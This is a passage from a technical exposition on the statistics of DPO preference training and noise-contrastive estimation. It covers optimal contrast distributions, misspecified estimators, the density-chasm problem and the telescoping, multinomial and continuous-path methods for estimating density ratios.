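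The analogy with Bayes is limited because a Bayesian grows more confident as evidence accumulates, whereas DPO's optimum depends on the win rates and not on the number of comparisons. Ten votes that split 6 to 4 have the same effect as ten thousand that split 6,000 to 4,000. But if a developer trains on the ten votes, makes the result the new reference and trains on the same votes again, those votes count twice. The developer therefore controls how strongly the evidence counts through beta and the number of rounds.

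The optimum is unique only if a chain of wins leads from any response to any other. If one response never loses, its fitted strength grows without limit and the reference stops mattering. In CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with four responses and about 17 annotators per prompt, 1,320 of 1,399 prompts meet the condition for uniqueness. The condition always fails when a prompt has only one comparison, as in much preference data.

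Holliday and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo models with DPO on CoVal preferences, and the resulting probabilities closely matched their formula. This is good evidence that real networks can reach the theoretical optimum on responses that annotators have compared. The evidence doesn't extend to unseen responses, because the theory covers only the four candidates for each prompt and by design excludes how training on one response affects similar ones.

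Their figures also show how strong the prior can be. For one prompt, Mistral-Nemo's reference probabilities, rescaled to sum to one over the four responses, were about 0.9999997 for one response and roughly 1 in 77 trillion for another. At $\beta=1$, annotators would have to favour the unlikely response by 77 trillion to one to make the two equally likely under the trained policy. At $\beta=0.1$, the required odds are about 24 to 1, a win rate of 96%. With a prior this lopsided, a small $\beta$ is close to necessary, because human preferences would have almost no effect at $\beta=1$.

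With a small beta, ranking a response first can lower its probability. On that same prompt, with $\beta=0.1$, adding one annotator who ranked a response first cut its probability from 0.87 to 0.27. The extra ranking also changed the fitted strengths of the other responses, and the tenth power magnified the changes.

Reading the reference as a prior makes sense when annotators judge the text and the reference is a model worth staying close to. It gives a reason to keep the reference's probabilities for outputs the data do not cover. This reading is weaker when labels record which source an output came from, because the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ then serves as the evidence, and it is high for any output the rejected model seldom writes, whatever its quality.

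The choice between the two readings therefore depends on how the labels arose and on whether the developer wants to copy the chosen responses or improve the reference. The two readings lead to the same policy in one case, when the label records the source, $\beta=1$, and the rejected responses come from the reference. The optimum is then the preferred distribution, whatever distribution the reference and the rejected responses share. In the three-answer example, the optimum is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 whether the shared distribution is uniform or "mostly bad". With a limited number of pairs, the estimates are noisy, and the amount of noise depends on the shared distribution.

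## Which contrast distribution gives the most accurate estimate

In NCE, the user can choose the noise distribution, and statisticians have worked out how the random error of an estimate depends on that choice.

### Noise that matches the data

In the two-output example, A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.2, and we assume the only unknown is the probability of A. The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. For NCE with many samples, the squared bias is negligible and the variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples. The variance of an unbiased estimate cannot fall below the Cramér-Rao bound, which maximum likelihood reaches in large samples. Here the maximum likelihood estimate is the fraction of samples that are A, and the bound for $n$ data samples is $0.8\times0.2/n=0.16/n$. With 1,000 samples, the typical error is about 0.013.

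Gutmann and Hyvärinen showed in 2012 that when the noise has the same distribution as the data, NCE's error is $1+1/\nu$ times this bound, where $\nu$ is the number of noise samples per data sample. The error is therefore twice the best attainable error with one noise sample per data sample, and 1.1 times with ten.

In NCE, a learner can estimate $\theta$ even when the noise has the same distribution as the data. The score is $\log p_\theta-\log q$ with $q$ known, so a score of zero everywhere means that $p_\theta=q$. A wrong $\theta$ would predict differences between data and noise that are absent from the samples, and the loss would penalise it. A classifier with a free-form score would learn only that the two are indistinguishable. To use the data distribution as noise, though, the user would have to know it already.

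### The error for any noise distribution

Chehab and colleagues start from Gutmann and Hyvärinen's general error formula. With $n$ data samples, $\nu n$ noise samples and one unknown parameter $\theta$, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1}{I}-\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{\nu}\Bigr)\frac{m^2}{I^2}\right],\qquad m=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\bigl[g(y)\,(1-D(y))\bigr],\qquad I=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\bigl[g(y)^2\,(1-D(y))\bigr].$$

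Here $g(y)$ is the derivative of $\log p_\theta(y)$ with respect to $\theta$, taken at the true value. Statisticians call it the Fisher score; "sensitivity" avoids confusion with the classifier's score. $D(y)$ is the probability that the ideal classifier gives to $y$ being data:

$$D(y)=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{\nu\,q(y)}\right)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+\nu\,q(y)}.$$

The equation for $D$ in the 2022 paper lacks the logarithm. Without it, $D$ would exceed one half for every output, even those that are rare in the data.

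An output adds a lot to the information $I$ if it is common in the data, its probability is sensitive to $\theta$, and the noise produces it often enough to keep the classifier uncertain about its source. If the noise almost never produces an output, $1-D$ is near zero and data samples of that output add very little information about $\theta$. When the noise and data distributions match, $1-D$ equals $\nu/(1+\nu)$ everywhere, and $m$ is zero because sensitivities average to zero under the data. The formula then reduces to $1+1/\nu$ times the bound.

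In the two-output example, with one noise sample per data sample, noise that gives A and B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 is more accurate than noise that matches the data. It reduces the error from 2 times the bound to 1.375 times. Including more B's in the noise improves the estimate because B, the rarer output, is more sensitive. Raising A's probability from 0.80 to 0.81 increases it by 1.25% but reduces B's by 5%.

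### The best noise

The formula is too tangled to minimise over all noise distributions, even for a one-dimensional normal distribution. Chehab and colleagues therefore solved it in limiting cases. If noise samples vastly outnumber data samples, or if the noise is already very close to the data, the best noise is

$$q^{*}(y)\;\propto\;p(y)\,\bigl\|I_F^{-1}g(y)\bigr\|,$$

where $g$ is now a vector with one entry per parameter and $I_F$, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of $g g^{\top}$ under the data. With one parameter, this is the data density times the absolute sensitivity. To estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance one, the best noise is the bell curve multiplied by the distance from its centre. It has no density at the mean itself, where a small shift of the curve leaves its height unchanged, and it peaks one standard deviation to either side.

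Chehab and colleagues conjecture that in the opposite limit, with almost no noise samples, all the noise should sit on isolated points. In the one-parameter case, these are the points that maximise $p(y)\,g(y)^2$. For data with mean zero and variance one, they are $\pm\sqrt2$ when the mean is unknown and $\pm\sqrt5$ when the variance is. All the noise should go on one of the two points when estimating the mean, because their sensitivities differ, but any split works for the variance, because the sensitivities are equal. They call this a conjecture because Gutmann and Hyvärinen's proof that NCE works requires the noise to have some probability wherever the data do, and noise on isolated points does not meet that condition.

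The two-output example shows that noise on a single point can be enough. If every noise sample is B, the fit sets $p_\theta(B)$ to the share of B among the data, which is the maximum likelihood estimate, and $p_\theta(A)$ to the remainder. The error equals the bound, and this works because the model has one unknown and its probabilities must sum to one.

Chehab and colleagues checked the theory numerically on normal distributions. They first restricted the noise to the same family as the data, with equal numbers of samples:

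- For an unknown mean, the best noise mean lay a fixed distance above or below the true one.
- For an unknown variance, the best noise had 3.84 times the data's variance.
- For an unknown correlation between two variables, the best noise matched the data only when the true correlation was zero. When the true correlation was slightly positive, the best noise was negatively correlated.

They then modeled the noise as a histogram that could take any shape. The best histograms matched the formulas in both limits, and the best one for equal numbers of samples closely resembled those found in the limits. All these tests had a single unknown parameter, whereas a language model has billions.

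### How many noise samples to use

Noise samples often take little computation to generate, and then using more of them is better. Chehab and colleagues instead fix the total number of data and noise samples, which suits a user who has plenty of data but limited computing time. Under this constraint, if the noise distribution matches the data distribution, the error is proportional to $(1+\nu)^2/\nu$. This is 4 at $\nu=1$ and 12.1 at either $\nu=10$ or $\nu=1/10$, so an even split is best. For other noise distributions an even split is generally not optimal, and in their examples the best share of noise was typically below half.

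DPO doesn't offer this choice, since each pair has one chosen and one rejected response. Losses that compare several responses at once do.

### When the normalising constant is unknown too

The 2022 analysis assumes that the model's probabilities already sum to one, but NCE is attractive mainly because it doesn't require this. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen, 2023) extends the analysis to models with an unknown normalising constant.

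If the constant is the only unknown, the best noise is instead the data distribution. In this case, NCE turns into importance sampling as the share of noise samples approaches 100%. Importance sampling estimates the sum of a positive function $f$ by averaging $f(y)/q(y)$ over samples from the noise distribution $q$. As the share of noise approaches zero, NCE turns into the reverse method, which averages $q(y)/f(y)$ over the data and inverts the result. Importance sampling has infinite error if the noise has much thinner tails than the data, and the reverse method has infinite error if the noise has much thicker ones. NCE uses both kinds of sample, and its error typically stays finite in either case, although it can become very large when the two distributions barely overlap.

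If both the constant and the other parameters are unknown, the sensitivity correction applies again but is weaker. The log of the constant affects every output's log-probability equally, so no output has zero sensitivity. For the normal distribution with unknown mean, the multiplier on the bell curve changes from $|x|$ to $\sqrt{1+x^2}$, so the density of the best noise distribution is no longer zero at the centre.

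In the 2023 paper, Chehab and colleagues are also more cautious about whether the best noise is worth pursuing. Computing it requires the true model, and it is harder to sample from than the data. The gain is also often small. In the normal-mean example with ten noise samples per data sample, the best noise lowers the error only from 1.10 to about 1.06 times the bound. They conclude that methods that move the noise towards the data distribution are probably close to optimal in practice.

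That conclusion partly supports the fallback of Rafailov and colleagues, which fine-tunes the reference on the chosen responses. Fine-tuning moves the denominator towards the preferred distribution, which is a good choice under NCE theory as long as the noise samples come from the same denominator. The fallback leaves the rejected responses unchanged, so a developer who followed the theory would also draw new ones from the fine-tuned model.

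### Noise contrastive alignment

The derivation of noise contrastive alignment, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, includes this requirement. The method is for data in which every response has a numerical reward $r$, and it has two versions, InfoNCA and NCA. The target policy is $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ favours high rewards more strongly.

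InfoNCA is the version already described, in which a classifier must pick the response from $\pi^*$ out of $K$ candidates. By Bayes' rule, the probability that response $i$ is the one from $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi^*(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$, because every other factor is common to all the candidates. It is therefore

$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j}e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ before training, so the method draws all $K$ responses from the reference and uses these probabilities as soft labels. The policy makes its own prediction from its implied rewards, $h(y)=\beta\log[\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

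$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,\log\frac{e^{h(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{h(y_j)}}.$$

DPO is the case with two responses and $\alpha\to0$, where only the term $-\log\sigma(h(y_w)-h(y_l))$ remains. The soft labels approach 1 and 0 as $\alpha$ shrinks. If the rewards differ by 1, the labels are 0.73 and 0.27 at $\alpha=1$, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at $\alpha=0.1$. The drawback is that, in the limit, the target policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses and the optimal gap between implied rewards is infinite. With human labels, disagreement among annotators keeps the gap finite, and DPO's usual derivation represents this disagreement with the Bradley-Terry model.

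The NCA version classifies one response at a time, as the original NCE does. The response comes from either $\pi^*$ or the reference, with equal chances, and the classifier must identify the source. For a preference pair the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(h(y_w))-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-h(y_w))-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-h(y_l)).$$

DPO depends only on the difference between the two implied rewards, so the probability of the chosen response can fall during training as long as that of the rejected response falls faster. NCA fixes the level of each implied reward. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the chosen responses became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA. On reasoning, coding and mathematics tests, the open model Mixtral-8×7B averaged 56.3 before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. Using four responses per prompt instead of two also raised the two versions' average score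 on general instruction tests from 81.9 to 83.5. This agrees with the NCE result that more noise samples help, though a language-model benchmark is a very indirect measure of statistical error.

The derivation assumes that the reference model wrote the responses, but in the training data for the instruction tests, various other models had written them. With unlimited data, this does not affect InfoNCA's optimum. Its soft labels depend only on the rewards, so the best implied reward is $r/\alpha$ plus a constant, whichever model wrote the responses. NCA is more sensitive to the source because it estimates the constant from the sampled responses. Take a uniform reference over a good, a middling and a bad answer, with $e^{r/\alpha}$ equal to 6, 1 and 1/6, and suppose that a weaker model supplies many responses per prompt, drawn with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At $\beta=1$, NCA's loss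 would be lowest if the policy could give the three answers probabilities of 2, 0.33 and 0.06. These sum to 2.39 rather than 1, so the best achievable policy is a compromise that depends on the weaker model. The benchmark results suggest that such conflicts did not severely harm performance in practice.

### Pairs need a different contrast distribution from single samples

The optimal-noise results concern a classifier that judges one sample at a time. DPO compares two, and the comparison cancels any constant in the scores. This changes the best contrast distribution even in the two-output example. Take $\beta=1$ and a reference that matches the rejected distribution, and write $q_A$ and $q_B$ for its probabilities. A pair is informative only when its members differ. A chosen A with a rejected B occurs with probability $0.8\,q_B$, and a chosen B with a rejected A with probability $0.2\,q_A$.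 The fitted difference in implied rewards is the log of the ratio of the two counts, and its variance for $n$ pairs is approximately

$$\frac1n\left(\frac{1}{0.8\,q_B}+\frac{1}{0.2\,q_A}\right).$$

The last column of the table gives this as an error in the probability of A. Both error columns are multiples of the Cramér-Rao bound, with one contrast sample per data sample.

| Contrast probability of A | Error of NCE | Error of DPO |
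|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (same as data) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.80 |
| 0.50 | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| 0.40 | 1.38 | 2.33 |
| 0.20 | 1.22 | 4.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | Infinite |

For DPO, the best contrast distribution in this example is proportional to the square root of the data distribution, which gives A a probability of two thirds. This is much closer to the data distribution than the best noise for NCE is. Putting all the noise on a single point is ideal for NCE here but useless for DPO. If every rejected response is B, then B is never preferred to A, and the fitted gap between them grows without limit. A developer who applied the optimal-noise results directly to DPO could therefore choose rejected responses that make it less accurate.

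### Random error and a wrong target

In all of these calculations, the contrast samples come from the distribution in the denominator. A poor choice of that distribution makes the estimate less accurate, but more data makes up for this. If the samples come from a different distribution, the quantity being estimated changes.

In the earlier two-output example, the rejected responses have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 while the reference has 0.5 for each, and this mismatch puts A at 0.857 instead of 0.80. With 1,000 pairs, the typical error is 0.019 with a matched reference and 0.059 with the mismatched one. With 100,000 pairs, the matched error falls to 0.002, but the mismatched error is still 0.057. Beyond about 100 pairs, the mismatch shifts the target by more than the random error with a matched reference.

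Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derive DPO in a way that makes the shift visible. They treat the rejected response as a sample that helps to estimate a normalising constant, and they keep its source, $\mu$, separate from the reference. The distribution that their method fits to the chosen responses is not the policy. It is

$$p_\theta(y)\;\propto\;\mu(y)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

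If the fit is perfect, $p_\theta$ equals the preferred distribution, and solving for the policy gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_w/\mu)^{1/\beta}$, up to a normalizing constant. Pan and colleagues found the same optimum, with $\mu$ as the rejected distribution. Chen, Liu and colleagues use the derivation mainly to justify hard negatives, which are rejected responses that already score highly under the current policy.

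When annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the source of the responses doesn't change the optimum, so the choice of where to sample again affects only random error. The optimum still depends on the reference, so a larger dataset cannot make up for a poor reference.

### Which preference pairs are most informative

The closest counterpart of the NCE error formula for annotated pairs is in the work of Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*. They assume Bradley-Terry annotators and a policy able to represent the true reward. For any way of sampling pairs, they show that the covariance of the fitted parameters is at most a constant times the inverse of

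$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)\;\,d\,d^{\top}\Bigr],\qquad \Delta=r(a)-r(b),\qquad d=\nabla_\theta r(a)-\nabla_\theta r(b).$$

The first factor, the variance of the label, is 0.25 when the two responses are equally good and 0.026 when one beats the other 36 times out of 37, so for the same $d$ the close comparison gives almost ten times as much information. The second factor is large when the two responses depend on the model's parameters in different ways. Informative pairs are therefore similar in quality but different in content.

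NCE's information $I$ also sums label variance times squared sensitivity over all the samples, because $p(1-D)$ equals $(p+\nu q)\,D(1-D)$. DPO replaces the sensitivity of one output with the difference between the sensitivities of two outputs. In both formulas, a pair whose label is nearly certain adds little information, which is a reason not to pair a strong model with a far weaker one.

Feng and colleagues turn this into a sampling method. Half the time, it draws both responses from the current policy. Otherwise, it draws one from a version of the policy tilted towards high implied reward and the other from a version tilted away from it. They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, using a separate reward model instead of human annotators and the same fixed reference in every run. In the second round of training, it reached a reward of −9.80 at a KL divergence of 25.0 from the reference, compared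 with −10.16 and 35.2 for ordinary sampling from the policy. It reached the baselines' final rewards with about 40% less training. These results fit the theory but can't show that it explains the gains, because sampling also affects how training proceeds.

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) studies how the choice of sampler affects the speed of convergence, assuming exact gradients and so no random error. With uniform sampling of pairs, the distance from the optimum shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. With the paper's proposed sampler, which depends on the current policy, the distance is roughly squared at each step, so 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. A sampler can therefore speed up convergence without making the final estimate more precise.

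### When the policy cannot represent the reward

NCE guarantees that the choice of noise affects only the random error when the model family contains the data distribution. The corresponding condition for DPO is that some setting of the network's weights makes its implied reward equal to the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when this condition fails, DPO finds the closest reward the network can represent, weighting each pair by its frequency in the data. The choice of pairs then changes which reward DPO learns, even with unlimited data and annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

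Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ that gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. This policy can raise the first response only by lowering the second, which is the best one. At $\beta=1$, the outcome depends on which pair dominates the data:

| Dominant pair | Final probabilities | Average reward |
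|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| First and third | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| First and second | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Second and third | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 2.75 |

In the second row, every label is correct on average, but training makes the policy worse than the reference. This policy is far less flexible than a language model, and we can't tell from this example how large the effect is in a real language model.

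*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of error: too few pairs, too small a network, and preferences that no set of rewards can explain. It measures the third by adding the log-odds of preference around a triangle of responses, a sum that is always zero under the Bradley-Terry model. For the three answers with 60% preferences discussed earlier, the log-odds are 0.41 from A to B, 0.41 from B to C and −0.41 from C back to A, so they sum to 0.41. The average of the squared sum over random triples, which larger networks and more pairs do not reduce, appears in the paper's upper bound on the excess DPO loss and, under extra assumptions, in a lower bound.

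Their analysis assumes that both responses in a pair come from the same distribution, which need not be the reference, so it doesn't cover datasets that take chosen responses from one model and rejected responses from another. They also measure success relative to the reference, as the share of comparisons in which training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. A policy trained from the "mostly bad" reference therefore scores well even though it still produces the bad answer half the time.

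## What goes wrong when the two distributions barely overlap

A classifier can label almost every sample correctly and still give a density ratio that is wrong by many orders of magnitude. The label depends only on the sign of the log-ratio, but DPO's optimal policy also depends on its size. The further apart the two distributions are, the less the size of the log-ratio affects the loss.

### Two Gaussians that move apart

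Let $p$ be a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance 1, and let $q$ have mean $-m$ and the same variance. Then

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{(x+m)^2-(x-m)^2}{2}=2mx.$$

Since $x$ averages $m$ under $p$, the KL divergence is $2m^2$ nats, which is 2 nats at $m=1$ and 18 nats at $m=3$. The best classifier assigns every positive $x$ to $p$. It is right 84% of the time at $m=1$ and 99.87% at $m=3$.

Suppose that $m=3$ and that the classifier's score is a slope times $x$. The correct slope is 6.

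| Slope | Accuracy | Average loss | Implied KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 0.0067 | 9 |
| 6 (correct) | 99.87% | 0.0038 | 18 |
| 12 | 99.87% | 0.0052 | 36 |

The three trained classifiers label every sample identically, and each has reduced the initial loss by about 99% or more, but their density ratios are very different. At $x=3$, the centre of $p$, the true ratio is about 66 million. A slope of 3 gives about 8,000, and a slope of 12 gives about 4 quadrillion.

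A limited dataset may not reveal these small differences in loss, because they come from rare samples near zero or beyond it. Only one sample in 740 falls on the wrong side of zero at $m=3$, and only about one in 3.5 million at $m=5$. With 100 samples from each distribution at $m=3$, there is a 76% chance that none does. When none does, the loss keeps falling as the slope grows, so no finite slope is best. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) uses the same pair of Gaussians to show that the number of samples needed to avoid this outcome grows exponentially with $m^2$.

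Pairs are even easier to classify. If the classifier is given one sample from each distribution, as in DPO, the best rule at $m=3$ gets the order wrong only once in about 90,000 pairs. About nine in ten datasets of 10,000 pairs would contain no misordered pair, and on those datasets the logistic loss would have no finite minimum.

### The density-chasm problem

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) named this failure the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments, a single classifier's estimates became severely inaccurate once the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats.

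The simplest demonstration by Rhodes and colleagues uses two Gaussians centred at zero, with standard deviations of one millionth and 1. The classifier has a single adjustable parameter, and its formula can represent the true ratio exactly. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the estimate was still far from the truth. They found the best parameter value by searching over a grid, so the error was not caused by a poor optimiser. Among 10,000 samples from the broad Gaussian, the closest to zero is typically about 100 of the narrow Gaussian's standard deviations away, so the classifier can put its boundary almost anywhere in that gap.

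The error fell very slowly with more data, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in sample size. Two other common classification losses failed in the same way.

The 20-nat figure is only a rule of thumb. In this example, the divergence from the narrow Gaussian to the broad one is 13 nats, but the divergence from the broad one to the narrow one is about 500 billion nats.

### Twenty nats in a short answer

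Text reaches this range quickly because KL divergences add up over tokens. Suppose the model that wrote the chosen responses gives its own tokens about 10% more probability, on average, than the model that wrote the rejected ones does. The difference is about 0.1 nat per token, which adds up to 20 nats over 200 tokens and 100 nats over 1,000. Models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, such as the two that supplied Olmo 3's pairs, probably differ by more than 0.1 nat per token.

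In DPO, changing the reference alone does not close the gap between the preferred and rejected distributions, because the classifier must still learn their ratio from the same responses.

A smaller $\beta$ puts the optimal policy further from the reference. At $\beta=0.1$, a log-ratio of 20 nats in the data requires the policy to move 200 nats relative to the reference. Training usually stops long before that, so the final policy depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on the formula for the optimum.

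This problem is less severe for pairs that an annotator has compared, because a 75% win rate still means a reward gap of only 1.1, however improbable either response is under the distribution that produced the other.

### Too few samples

A classifier may fail to find the right ratio for two separate reasons. The samples may not contain enough information, or the optimiser may take too long to reach the minimum, even with unlimited data.

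Chehab, Hyvärinen and Risteski (2023), in *Provable benefits of annealing for estimating normalizing constants*, study the use of NCE to estimate the log normalising constant of a distribution that is otherwise known. They prove that for exponential families, which include the Gaussians, the mean squared error grows at least exponentially with the squared distance between the parameters of the data and noise distributions. For the Gaussians at $\pm m$, the exponential factor is $e^{m^2/2}$, which is 1.6 at $m=1$, 90 at $m=3$ and about 270,000 at $m=5$. The sample size would have to increase by the same factor to offset it.

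### A loss that is too flat

*Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) studies the second failure and assumes exact gradients to remove sampling error. The task is to learn the mean and normalising constant of a Gaussian with variance 1 when the noise is another Gaussian with variance 1. If the model starts at the noise distribution, its loss is $\log 2$. The minimum loss is exponentially small, on the order of $e^{-m^2/2}$ in the notation above.

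The loss is also extremely flat around that minimum but curves sharply near the starting point. The sharp curvature limits the step size gradient descent can safely use, and at that step size the tiny gradients near the minimum barely move the model. Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent then needs exponentially many steps. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, but it doesn't avoid the problem because its standard step size is exponentially small here. The proofs cover only standard step sizes, so a well-chosen schedule might still work.

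The first proposed remedy is normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that every step has the same size, however flat the loss is. For the Gaussian task, the number of steps needed becomes polynomial in the distance between the means. For other distributions, it depends on how much the curvature at the minimum differs between directions. If the loss is far flatter in one direction than in another, fixed-length steps make slow progress along the flatter one.

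The second remedy, an exponential loss, controls that difference. In place of the logistic loss, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\sqrt{\frac{q(x)}{p_\theta(x)}}+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\sqrt{\frac{p_\theta(x)}{q(x)}}.$$

The minimum is again at $p_\theta=p$, where the curvature in every direction contains the same small factor, $\int\sqrt{p(x)q(x)}\,dx$, which measures the overlap between $p$ and $q$. For the two Gaussians it equals $e^{-m^2/2}$, or 0.011 at $m=3$. Normalising the gradient cancels this factor, and the remaining curvature is that of a distribution halfway between $p$ and $q$. Liu and colleagues prove that using this loss with normalised gradients needs only polynomially many steps for exponential families under some regularity conditions.

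In tests with 100 updates on Gaussians of 1 and 16 dimensions, normalised gradient descent came much closer to the true parameters than ordinary gradient descent, and adding the exponential loss brought it closer still. Normalisation also sped up training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. However, the exponential loss can be numerically unstable when the distributions are far apart, which is when it is most needed. Neither method makes up for missing data, and if the samples separate perfectly, the exponential loss has no finite minimum either.

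Language-model developers seldom use plain gradient descent. Common optimisers such as Adam scale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, which resembles normalisation. The shortage of informative samples may therefore be the more serious problem for developers, although Liu and colleagues' theorems do not cover such optimisers.

### Chains of intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues proposed to replace one large gap with several small ones. If $p_1,\dots,p_{k}$ lie between $p$ and $q$, then

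$$\log\frac{p}{q}=\log\frac{p}{p_1}+\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}+\dots+\log\frac{p_k}{q}.$$

A separate classifier estimates each term. For the Gaussians at $\pm3$, two intermediate Gaussians with means 1 and −1 are enough to make every task easy to learn from. The three log-ratios are $2x-4$, $2x$ and $2x+4$, which sum to the correct $6x$. Each neighbouring pair is only 2 nats apart, so the best classifier is wrong 16% of the time and even a small dataset contains many informative samples.

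The method needs samples from the intermediate distributions but not their densities. For continuous data, Rhodes and colleagues make each sample by taking a weighted sum of a random sample from $p$ and one from $q$. For discrete data, they take some components from one sample and the rest from the other.

In the example with the very narrow Gaussian, the chain was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. It also remained accurate at 80 nats in a test on Gaussians with up to 320 dimensions. On MNIST, the chain improved the model's fit by about 360 nats per image when the noise was a simple Gaussian, but the two methods were almost equal when the noise came from a neural network already fitted to the images. That agrees with the earlier finding that noise close to the data is nearly optimal.

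Chehab and colleagues explain part of the gain by proving that, when estimating normalising constants, a chain can reduce the error from exponential to polynomial in the parameter distance. Their chain averages the log-densities of the two end distributions with gradually changing weights. A chain that averages the densities instead remains exponentially inefficient if the weights change at an even rate, but a different schedule can make it close to optimal. The proofs assume exact, independent samples from every intermediate distribution, which practical sampling methods only approximate.

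### Classifiers used where they were not trained

The telescoping sum is valid only if every term is evaluated at the same $x$. In the Gaussian chain, the classifier for means −1 and −3 is trained on almost no samples near 3, yet the sum uses its score there. A linear score extrapolates correctly in this case, but a neural network might not.

Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but found no harm from it in their experiments. They suggested that sharing parameters between the classifiers helps each one to generalise. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, argue that the mismatch does cause harm. They built a chain with three intermediate distributions between narrow Gaussians centred at −1 and 1. Each classifier was accurate on its own training distribution, but on samples from the two ends of the chain,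 both the individual classifiers and their combined estimate of the density ratio were inaccurate.

Their alternative trains one classifier to identify which of several distributions produced a sample. The classes are $p$, $q$ and at least one auxiliary distribution that overlaps both. If the classifier gives class $i$ the score $h_i(x)$, then with unlimited data

$$h_p(x)-h_q(x)=\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

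wherever any of the distributions has some probability. The classifier trains on all the regions at once, so there is no separate link to extrapolate. In one dimension, a single heavy-tailed auxiliary distribution was enough.

### Features that make the ratio easier to learn

Choi and colleagues try to bring the two distributions closer together in a feature space. They train an invertible neural network on a mixture of samples from $p$ and $q$, so that the mixture's features resemble a standard Gaussian, and then estimate the ratio from the features. Since the network is invertible, the ratio of the feature densities equals the original ratio. The method needs no intermediate samples, and it improved the estimate for two Gaussians that were 9 nats apart.

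Srivastava and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the method cannot reduce the KL divergence. The features may make the ratio easier for a particular classifier to fit, but they do not make the two distributions overlap more. The table shows their comparison of the methods on two pairs of one-dimensional Gaussians, with 100,000 samples in total.

| Method | Estimate when the true KL is 200 nats | Estimate when the true KL is 356 nats |
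|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 22 | 20 |
| Learned features | 15 | 14 |
| Telescoping chain | 136 | 208 |
| Multinomial classifier | 203 | 360 |

The multinomial classifier's success depends partly on its quadratic scores, which can represent the ratio of two Gaussians exactly. At the centre of $p$, the density of $q$ is so low that no sample from $q$ would appear. The data can show that the density is very low, but not how low, so the estimate has to come from the quadratic formula. Srivastava and colleagues also tested quadratic scores on distributions with heavier tails, where the formula is only approximate, and the errors stayed within about 10%. But they give no bound on the error, and the method overestimated one 100-nat divergence by 20 nats.

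### Continuous paths

A chain can also have infinitely many links. Let $p_t$ change smoothly from $p_0$ at $t=0$ to $p_1$ at $t=1$. Then

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)\,dt.$$

A network learns the derivative inside the integral, called the time score, and adding up its values along the path gives the ratio. The true time score is unavailable because the formula for $p_t$ is unknown for real data. An earlier method avoided needing it by using a loss that requires differentiating the network twice, which is slow.

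*Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) makes the target computable by fixing one data point at a time. A sample $x$ on the path is a weighted sum of a data point and Gaussian noise. Given the data point, $x$ follows a Gaussian whose time score has a simple formula. The time score the network needs is the average of these simple scores over the data points that could have produced $x$, so the network can learn it by ordinary regression on the simple scores.

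On MNIST, a version that predicts one component of the time score per dimension took 58 milliseconds per training step, compared with 347 for the earlier method, and fitted the images about equally well. The plain version could not be trained on MNIST. Yu and colleagues also prove an error bound that includes the network's error at real data points, averaged over all $t$. At small $t$, however, the training samples are mostly noise and look nothing like real data, so Srivastava and colleagues' objection to chains also applies to continuous paths.

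### When only an average is needed

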